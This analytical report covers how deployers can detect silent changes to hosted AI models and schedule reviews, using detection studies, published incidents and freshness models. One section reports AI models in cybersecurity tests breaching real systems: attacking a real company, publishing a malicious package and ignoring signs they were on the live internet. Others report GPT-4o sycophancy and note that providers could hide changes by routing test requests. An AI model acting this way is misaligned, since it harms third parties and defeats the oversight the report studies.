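In the log-probability study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. The published weights of these models are fixed, but each host runs them on its own software and can alter them. Rates differed between providers, from 2.2 changes per endpoint-year at Fireworks to none at Hyperbolic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on the paid version of a free endpoint, which supports the method but means that the study counted some underlying changes twice.

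The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, they would have shown about six, and if changes occurred independently, the probability of seeing none would be only about 3 in 1,000. OpenAI's endpoints therefore seem to have been more stable than average, though the data would still fit a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint-year. This doesn't conflict with Facchini's evidence of a modest change in GPT-4.1, because the published tracking records end in December 2025 and Facchini's comparison ran until September 2026. The stability also depended on the endpoint and not only on the model, since the study flagged a change in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on Microsoft's Azure.

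Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change.

One of the eight changes detected in the border-input study has been publicly confirmed. The monitoring had flagged Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and on 29 January 2026 the company recorded in its changelog that it had redirected requests for that model to a different one, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more of the changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected the same model on 23 January, so Chauvin and colleagues suspect that other hosts made a similar swap.

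Several things could explain why one rate is almost three times the other. The border-input study lasted 23 days and recorded only eight changes, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 4.7 because of chance alone. If hosts were replacing the same old models in the same weeks, as the DeepSeek cases suggest, such a short study could easily catch an unusually busy period. The studies also watched different endpoints. OpenAI's accounted for 16% of the watching time in the log-probability study, and excluding them raises that study's rate to 1.03.

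The studies also used different alarm rules. The border-input study counted a change only if the endpoint had been steady for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. It could not count changes near the start or end of the 23 days, so its estimate of 2.4 is more likely to be too low than too high. The log-probability study's rule ignored small shifts. For planning, this evidence supports only a rough estimate of one to a few detectable changes per endpoint a year for open-weight models on commercial hosts.

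### Why an hourly test needs a stricter rule

An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate runs 8,760 times a year, so it will give about 8,760 × 0.05 = 438 false alarms on a model that never changes. Across 189 endpoints, that makes nearly 83,000 false alarms a year. If an endpoint really changes 0.86 times a year and each change sets off one alarm, only about 1 alarm in 500 is real.

To average one false alarm per endpoint a year, an hourly test would need a significance level of 1 in 8,760, or about 0.01%. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce p-values that small.

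Every hour, the log-probability study instead compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and greater than 1.0. The first threshold allows for endpoints that are always noisy, and the second screens out small shifts on quiet ones.

That minimum is high, since an S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the field rule would not flag most changes of that size. The 37 suspected changes are therefore the large ones, and the study gives little evidence of how often providers make small ones. The rule could also miss a change that a provider phases in over several weeks, because it compares one day with the next.

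The border-input study instead counted a difference as a change only if it lasted four days. An input that is evenly split between two tokens will give the same token three times in a row on a quarter of days, even if nothing has changed. All five inputs will do this on the same day about one day in a thousand, or roughly once every 19 days across 53 endpoints. Such a coincidence is very unlikely to last four days, but the wait means that the tester learns of a real change at least four days late.

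*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the central trade-off in monitoring as one between fewer false alarms and a shorter delay. A better statistical method can improve one without worsening the other. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied teams that use one AI model as a judge to score another's answers. A common way to check the judge is to compare its scores with human ones over a rolling window and rerun a test at the 5% significance level after each new observation. In Li's experiments, this gave a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, the alarm came before the change.

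Li replaced the repeated test with a betting scheme. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, at each observation, that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. Raising the alarm only at that point therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for the whole monitoring period, instead of 5% every hour.

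### What the alarm can't tell

Even a reliable alarm shows only that the distribution of answers to the test prompts has changed. One of the 37 suspected changes, on a small Llama-based model at Chutes, changed the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because the host had made a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens.

The size of the statistical difference also only weakly predicts the effects of a change. When Gao and colleagues compared hosts of the same Llama models on programming problems, the statistical distance between two hosts' answers explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Judging whether a change is material therefore requires a separate test of the behaviour that matters.

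An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but altered its settings, for example by adding a neutral system prompt or asking for answers in a particular format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits under each of the minor alterations, while DeepSeek's Flash model passed at most 1% under the moderate ones. A failed audit is therefore not enough evidence to accuse a host of secretly swapping models. The cause matters less when deciding whether to retest, because a new system prompt can alter behaviour as much as new weights can.

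If the tester uses another model to mark the answers, that judge may have changed instead of the product. To check for this, Li has the current judge regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. A change in the product can't affect those answers, so if their marks shift, the judge has changed. When Li silently replaced one Gemini judge with another, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

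An alarm is stronger evidence of a change than silence is of no change, because a test can only detect changes that affect the requests it sends. Log-probability tracking that sends the letter "x" would not detect a loosened filter for questions about biological weapons, because "x" does not trigger that filter. It would also miss changes to tools, to the handling of long conversations, or to the routing of difficult questions. A provider could also make answers shorter without affecting their first token. All three methods in the 2025 benchmark had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model's weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

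A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test requests and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues report no case of this. Providers can also make testing harder, whether or not they mean to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests that came through OpenRouter, although its own API still accepted requests for one token. If the model uses all 16, hourly tracking costs about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14.

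## What do known incidents show about when a review should have started?

Outside tests can show that a hosted model changed, but usually only the company responsible can say exactly when, in which layer, and what it had tested first. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published such accounts of several incidents since early 2025. Many of these incidents affected consumer products, but they arose in layers that API customers also depend on. In some cases the company released a change without reviewing it, and in others it reviewed the change but its tests missed the problem. More frequent reviews would help in the first situation, but they do little good if the tests can't find the fault.

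### Changes that escaped review

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, an employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to an xAI co-founder quoted by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Because xAI let users read the prompt, several of them spotted the new line, and the company then removed it.

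Somebody changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, on the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The fault lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

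xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. These measures did not prevent a worse fault in July. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code that feeds Grok brought back a set of old instructions, one of which encouraged it to be blunt and not to worry about giving offence. Grok went on to post antisemitic comments and praise Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It then found the responsible lines through experiments that included removing instructions.

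That timeline may start too late. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI had also changed the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed, the problem began several days before the code update. US lawmakers asked xAI in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. xAI mentions no such evaluations in its public statements on the two incidents.

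Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were harder to see. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The problem grew from 29 August and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models, including Sonnet 4. A fault in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips, also affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

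Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the faults. The Decoder reported that Anthropic later admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and quality checks in more places, which suggests that its tests had been too coarse and its infrastructure checks too few.

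A customer's own tests could easily have missed the routing error too. If the error was spread evenly across requests, about 48 questions in a 300-question test would have gone to the wrong servers during the worst hour. On a day when the error affected 1% of requests, only three would have, and the customer would probably have put any odd answers down to chance.

### Reviews that missed the problem

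OpenAI did review the GPT-4o update that it released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

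Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, had expert staff try the model by hand, and gave it to a small group of users in a trial. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

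By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, usage data and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026 with three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. The changes affected the harness but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in unusual detail the checks that came before each change.

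On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence on most tasks and much shorter waits. The company told users about the change within the product, but they soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and it restored high effort on 7 April.

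The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn, so the model no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released the fix on 10 April.

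The programmer Simon Willison usually worked by returning to sessions he had left idle, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in them than in fresh ones. A test suite of short, uninterrupted sessions would never have triggered the bug, however often Anthropic ran it.

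On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing beforehand had shown no decline. While investigating the earlier complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

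A drop of that size is hard to detect in a small test. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, for example, a tester who gave each version a separate random set of tasks would need nearly 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number needed. The choice of tasks also matters, since Anthropic reports the drop on only one of its broader evaluations.

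With both GPT-4o and the reasoning effort default, the company had some evidence of the problem before release and decided to go ahead. Neither case fits neatly under missing reviews or inadequate tests, and a different review date would not have changed the decision. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on the basis of expert judgement even when its numerical results look good.

### Intrusions during cybersecurity tests

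Of these cases, the one involving Anthropic's assessments took the longest to detect. Before a release, Anthropic runs cybersecurity tests against simulated targets, which outside partners often build. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records.

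Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a configuration error had given the models internet access, although their instructions stated that they had none. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

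A user complaint could not have started this review, because the models were running in tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic or its partner already held transcripts containing the evidence, but Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, for most evaluations, it had run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

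In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic came across a set that the first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. It revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concluding that the models ignored or explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and acted recklessly to complete their task.

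The evidence against Mythos 5 was particularly strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the target was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but was about as likely to carry on. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet made it abandon its original route.

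Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about what was real. Anthropic has now added one. In a simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

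The reassessment also uncovered an earlier decision much like OpenAI's. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some of the exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers removing those exercises a mistake.

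This case shows how much the speed of a review depends on what the reviewers want to know. Anthropic found the first three intrusions in one day but did not publish a full assessment of the models' behaviour until September. The review was still incomplete then, because Anthropic had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

### Lags and review rules

Time to detection in the table ends when the company recognised the problem or outsiders publicly documented it, whichever came first. Individual users often noticed something earlier. For the two test intrusions, the table counts time from the incident, because Anthropic gives no date for the configuration error, and treats the halt to testing on 23 July as the correction. The last column gives the chance that a review would fall between the change and its correction if reviews took place every 91 days, starting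 on a random day.

| Case and start | Layer | Who noticed | Time to detection | Time to correction | Chance of a quarterly review in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System prompt | Users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 24 April 2025 | Weights | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | 3 days | 5 days | 5% |
| Grok on South Africa, 14 May 2025 | System prompt | Users and a journalist | Less than a day | About a day at most | About 1% |
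| Grok antisemitism, 7 July 2025 | Code that supplied old instructions | xAI | Overnight | 16 hours, by disabling the bot | Under 1% |
| Claude routing error, 5 August 2025 | Routing | Users | About 4 weeks | 30 days | 33% |
| Claude output corruption, 25 August 2025 | Serving software | Users | About a week | 8 days for Sonnet 4 | 9% |
| Claude compiler fault, late August 2025 | Serving software | Users | 1 to 2 weeks | Almost 2 weeks | About 14% |
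| Claude Code effort default, 4 March 2026 | Harness | Users | Days | 34 days | 37% |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, 26 March 2026 | Harness | Users | At most 15 days | 15 days | 16% |
| Claude Code length limit, 16 April 2026 | System prompt | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | At most 4 days | 4 days | 4% |
| Intrusion during a test, January 2026 | Test environment | Anthropic | 6 to 8 months | About 6 months | 100% |
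| Earliest of the other intrusions, April 2026 | Test environment | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months | About 3 months | Over 90% |

A quarterly review would on average have coincided with about one of the nine dated faults in live services (the chances for each fault add up to 1.2), and it would still have needed a test that could find the fault. This comparison slightly underrates quarterly reviews, because most of the faults were short only because somebody complained. Without complaints, the faults would have lasted longer and a scheduled review would have been more likely to coincide with them.

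The test intrusions are the exception, because a review of all Anthropic's test transcripts at the end of March could have found the January incident before the April one happened. The same configuration error caused both, so correcting it everywhere might have prevented the later intrusions. Fixed review dates are most useful for faults like this, which persist and which nobody outside the company can report.

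A rule requiring a review at every update would have started the review on time in most of the cases, if the company counted changes to prompts, routing and serving software as updates. For the February and May changes to Grok, the rule would have needed technical enforcement, so that no employee could publish a prompt without a completed review. For the July Grok incident, the rule would also have had to cover code that could bring old instructions back. But OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update and Anthropic tested all three Claude Code changes, so both companies would have needed better tests or different decisions. The test intrusions occurred during the assessments that Anthropic runs before each release.

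Customers could have applied this rule to only a few of the changes. Anthropic told users about the new effort default. It introduced the length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, whose release would have prompted many customers to test anyway, but a customer who found a decline that day might well have blamed the new model. In their accounts of most of the other changes, the companies don't mention telling users at the time.

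User complaints led to the quickest corrections when the fault was obvious, as when Grok talked about South Africa under a picture of a dog. Complaints that Claude had become less capable were much harder to interpret. Anthropic began investigating reports about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the faults. A complaint trigger would therefore have started a review at about the time Anthropic began investigating, and correction would still have taken weeks.

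Better evidence from users can shorten that stage. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files and found that the model had begun doing less research before editing code. The symptoms closely matched the causes that Anthropic later identified, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). InfoQ also quotes a user who warned that people notice poor answers in a conversation, but errors in automated work may stay hidden until several tasks later. A deployer whose software uses the answers directly may receive no complaint until the damage has spread.

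Complaints can also lead to reviews that find no major fault. In October 2025, after reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse, Tibo and the Codex team found several small problems and some shifts in behaviour, but no large fault that explained a steady decline (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025). *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) still found a lower false-alarm rate for incidents raised by people (6.6%) than for those raised by automated monitors (11.0%). Nearly half of the services in that study were in development or preview, so monitoring of mature services may do better.

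Anthropic's search for intrusions was prompted by a different kind of event, an incident at another company. The search began within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. A review at every update had failed, and no user could have complained. This trigger depends on other companies publishing what went wrong, and on someone being responsible for checking whether the same thing could have happened at their own company.

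### Incidents that never become public

Published incidents probably overrepresent conspicuous faults that were detected quickly, because companies are most likely to explain a fault that many users have already noticed. They also leave out faults that nobody has detected. The long delays in the cybersecurity cases came to light only because Anthropic went back through old records, and similar searches elsewhere might reveal more.

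The selection also makes reviews before release look worse than they are. When a test catches a bad update, the company fixes or drops it and usually publishes nothing, so the known incidents can't show what share of faults such tests prevent. They also don't show which company has the most faults. Anthropic accounts for more than half the rows in the table, but it has also published unusually detailed investigations.

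The accounts come from companies with an interest in how the incidents are portrayed, and their first accounts can be wrong, as Anthropic's July diagnosis was. Many suspected changes have no public account, including most of those flagged in the two field studies led by Chauvin.

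## How do fixed dates, triggers and a mixture compare in numbers?

We can estimate which review rule works better on average with a small model, but not from published incidents. The model uses how often the system changes materially, how often somebody reviews it, and what share of the changes a trigger catches. We compare the rules by their out-of-date fraction, the share of time in which the system has changed materially since its last assessment.

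### Fixed dates alone

Suppose material changes happen at an average rate of L a year, and a change is equally likely on any day, however recent the last one was. If we split a period of t years into n short steps, the chance of a change in any one step is about Lt/n, so the chance of no change in the whole period is (1 − Lt/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−Lt), where e is about 2.718. This limit is the probability that an assessment made t years ago still holds.

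If a review takes place every T years, the age of the latest assessment runs evenly from 0 to T. Averaging e^(−Lt) over that range gives (1 − e^(−LT))/(LT), the share of time in which the assessment is up to date. The rest is the out-of-date fraction:

1 − (1 − e^(−LT))/(LT)

With four material changes a year and a review every six months, LT is 2 and the assessment is out of date 57% of the time. Quarterly reviews reduce that to 37% and monthly ones to 15%.

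Four changes a year is an assumption. The two field studies by Chauvin and colleagues measured 0.86 and 2.4 detectable changes per endpoint a year. At those rates, an assessment repeated every six months would be out of date 19% or 42% of the time. But not every detectable change is material, and the studies could have missed some material ones.

The same formula is well established in other fields. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived it for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that can change at any time. They checked the assumption of random changes against more than four months of data from 270 websites, and it fitted well. They also showed that if the search engine visits pages at random times, the up-to-date share is only 1/(1 + LT). A team that reviews twice a year on average, but only when somebody finds the time, would be out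 of date 67% of the time, compared with 57% with fixed dates.

Safety engineers use the formula for equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a system that shuts down a vessel when the pressure gets too high. Such equipment may fail unnoticed until the next test. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, derives the same expression and simplifies it to LT/2 when LT is below about 0.01. This approximation doesn't work for fast-changing AI services, since it would give 100% at LT = 2.

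The international standard that Vatn explains has four safety levels, and even the lowest requires the average probability of such a failure to be below 10%. An AI assessment is not a shutdown valve, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. With four changes a year, staying below 10% would take about 19 fixed-date reviews a year.

### Adding triggers

Suppose a trigger detects a share d of the changes and immediately starts a full review each time. With triggers alone, the assessment is out of date only when the trigger missed the most recent change, because each review also covers any earlier changes the trigger missed. The assessment is therefore out of date for a fraction 1 − d of the time, however often the system changes.

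When triggers are combined with fixed review dates, the assessment is out of date only if the system has changed at least once since the last scheduled review and the trigger missed the latest change. The fraction of time the assessment is out of date is therefore (1 − d) times the fraction with fixed dates alone. The mixture requires Ld triggered reviews and 1/T scheduled reviews a year.

While a triggered review is under way, people still rely on the old assessment. If the review takes w years, each caught change adds at most w years of out-of-date time, so the delay adds about L × d × w to the fraction. With L = 4, d = 0.8 and a one-week review, that is 4 × 0.8 × 1/52, or about 6 percentage points.

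| Rule, with four changes a year | Reviews a year | Out of date, instant reviews | A week for triggered reviews | A week for every review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, every six months | 2 | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Triggers alone, d = 0.8 | 3.2 | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Mixture, d = 0.8 | 5.2 | 11% | 17% | 18% |
| Calendar with as many reviews | 5.2 | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Triggers alone, d = 0.3 | 1.2 | 70% | 72% | 72% |
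| Mixture, d = 0.3 | 3.2 | 40% | 42% | 44% |
| Calendar with as many reviews | 3.2 | 43% | 43% | 47% |

With good triggers, the mixture clearly beats a calendar that takes the same resources. With poor triggers, its lead is three points with no delay and one point with a week's delay. The fourth column understates how well triggers perform, though, because it treats scheduled reviews as instant. If every review takes a week, each rule's up-to-date share shrinks by the same 7%, and the mixture keeps its three-point lead.

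The comparison depends mainly on d, the share of material changes that triggers catch, and nobody has measured it. A provider that logs its own changes could plausibly catch 80% of material changes. A customer who relies on changelogs and complaints may catch closer to 30%, since only a few of the changes behind the known incidents were ones that customers could have noticed in time.

Even at d = 0.8, the mixture no longer outperforms an equally costly calendar if triggered reviews take between three and four weeks longer than scheduled ones. This could easily happen if the organisation books staff in advance for scheduled reviews but has to find them for each triggered review.

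Without delays or false alarms, triggers alone always beat a calendar with the same number of reviews. The gap is d × e^(−1/d), which is 23 percentage points at d = 0.8, 7 at d = 0.5 and 1 at d = 0.3. But triggers alone don't limit how long an assessment can stay out of date. At d = 0.8, an out-of-date period lasts almost four months on average, and one in five lasts more than six months, which half-yearly reviews would prevent.

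The mixture in the table keeps its scheduled dates even if a trigger has just led to a review. If each scheduled review instead falls six months after the last review of either kind, the number of reviews drops from 5.2 to 4.0 a year and the out-of-date fraction rises from 11% to 13%. That is probably a good trade for most organisations, because it avoids repeating a recent review.

### Unreliable alarms

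So far, every trigger in this comparison has been a real change. Real alarms are much less reliable. Search engines, for example, receive notices that websites publish when a page changes. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) studied notices that earlier research had treated as perfect. They found that fewer than half of the real changes came with a notice, and fewer than one in five notices followed a real change. One reason is that websites and search engines disagree about what counts as a change. A provider's changelog has the same problem, since the changes the provider chooses to list may not match those the deployer considers material.

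Suppose triggers for an AI service were about that good, catching half of four changes a year and producing four false alarms for every real one. Acting on every alarm would mean ten reviews a year. Reviews prompted by false alarms would still pick up earlier changes that the trigger missed. The assessment would be out of date 17% of the time, compared with 18% for ten reviews a year on fixed dates. If triggered reviews were delayed by a week, they would do worse than the fixed dates.

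Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that it is better to combine weak signals with the time since the last review than to act on each one. The probability that an assessment still holds falls steadily with time, at the rate of the changes that give no signal, and drops further with each alarm. If one alarm in five is real, each alarm cuts the probability by a fifth, which in this example is equivalent to another 41 days without a review. The tester adds these days to the time since the last review and starts a new review when the total reaches a limit. If four alarms in five are real and the trigger catches 80% of changes, one alarm counts as about two years, so the tester should act on it immediately.

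The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is a similar statistical method for measurements. Each day, the tester takes the score's departure from normal, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a small lasting shift builds up.

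If daily scores are independent and normally distributed, a cumulative-sum test with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 930 days. It detects an upward shift of one standard deviation after about 10 days. A rule that triggers an alarm when a single day's score is more than three standard deviations above the mean gives a false alarm about once in 740 days, but takes 44 days to detect the same shift. For very large shifts, the single-day rule is just as good. Chauvin and colleagues suggest the cumulative-sum approach as an alternative to their own alarm rule.

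The delay w includes the wait for an alarm. If detection takes 10 days and the review another week, the assessment under the mixture with d = 0.8 is out of date about 25% of the time instead of 11%. That is still slightly better than the 30% for fixed dates that require the same review effort.

### Periodic and event-based control

Control engineers face the same choice when they decide how often a controller should measure and correct a machine. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Bernhardsson and Åström (1999) studied how to keep a simple, randomly drifting quantity near zero. They compared a periodic controller, which acts at fixed times, with an event-based one, which acts only when the quantity has drifted by a set amount.

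At the same average rate of action, the periodic controller left an error variance 4.7 times as large as the event-based controller did. It would have had to act 4.7 times as often to match the event-based controller. Part of the difference arose because only the event-based controller could reset the quantity to zero instantly. When both controllers could do so, the ratio was 3.

The review model happens to give a similar ratio for good triggers. A calendar would need about 16 reviews a year to match the mixture's 11%, roughly three times the mixture's 5.2. With d = 0.3 the ratio falls to 1.1, so the control result does not apply to poor triggers. In Bernhardsson and Åström's main analysis, the controller detects every crossing of the limit immediately, which an outside customer of an AI service can't do.

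Later work found that event triggers can lose their advantage when communication is worse. *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2017) shows that the timing of a trigger carries information about the system, but that this information goes stale in transit. At a critical delay, the loss exactly cancels the gain. *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus* (Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer, 2022) adds delays and lost messages to a system of several controllers on a shared network. When the network was busy, event triggering could do worse than a fixed schedule with the same average number of messages. Review teams could have the same problem if one provider's update set off triggers for all their products in the same week.

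*Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control* (2023) reports that, against worst-case disturbances, event triggering can't improve on the best periodic controller while also transmitting less often. This limit matters to designers who care more about the worst case than the average.

### The best interval

More frequent reviews always reduce the out-of-date fraction, so the best interval depends on cost. Suppose a review costs K and each unreviewed change does harm worth h a year until a review finds it. Reviews cost K/T a year. A change waits half an interval on average, so L changes a year cause expected harm of LhT/2. The total is

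K/T + LhT/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/(Lh))

Because of the square root, a rough estimate of the harm is often good enough. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long as the one calculated.

The formula is exact if the harms from separate changes add up. If an out-of-date assessment instead causes harm of h a year, however many changes have accumulated, the formula works only when LT is small, and the exact condition is 1 − (1 + LT)e^(−LT) = KL/h.

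In an invented case, a system changes four times a year, and each year spent with an out-of-date assessment causes $100,000 of harm. For an automated test that costs $100, the simple formula gives an interval of 8.2 days and the exact condition gives 8.4. For a full review that costs $20,000, the simple formula gives 115 days, but the exact condition gives 273. Reviewing every 115 days would cost about $106,500 a year in reviews and harm, more than the $100,000 from never reviewing. Reviewing every 273 days would save only 5% compared with never reviewing. If a review costs $25,000 (h/L) or more, no schedule pays for itself.

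Research on search engines has also found that fast-changing things can be the least worth checking. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) describes earlier work in which the best use of a limited budget was often to ignore the pages that change most frequently. Ignoring changes to an AI service would be a poor response. A deployer could instead slow them by moving from an alias to a pinned version, or rely on cheaper tests. The calculation also treats harm as an average cost, which is a weak guide when harm could be catastrophic.

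Maintenance engineers have long used the same square-root formula. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on equipment such as standby generators and stored missiles, derives it by balancing the cost of checks against the cost of undetected failures. The chapter notes that it has the same form as the classical formula for how often a business should reorder stock. Small errors in timing add little to the expected cost. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compared the best schedule for one example with three quicker approximations, and none of the approximations raised the expected cost by more than 0.5%.

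Triggers lengthen the best interval between scheduled reviews, because those reviews then need to find only the changes that the triggers missed. In the formula, L becomes (1 − d)L. With d = 0.8, the interval is 2.2 times as long, so the $100 test could run every 18 days instead of every 8.

### Clustered changes, shared blind spots and failed reviews

Changes to AI services cluster around releases rather than arriving evenly at random. For example, OpenAI repaired the image handling of two GPT-6 models three days after launching them. If the four changes a year came as two same-day pairs, half-yearly reviews would be out of date 37% of the time instead of 57%. When changes cluster, the formula therefore overstates how long reviews are out of date. Clustering also matters for triggers, because a review that starts on release day may be out of date by the end of the week. A quick test at release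 would cover the first days, and a fuller review once the fixes have slowed would stay current for longer.

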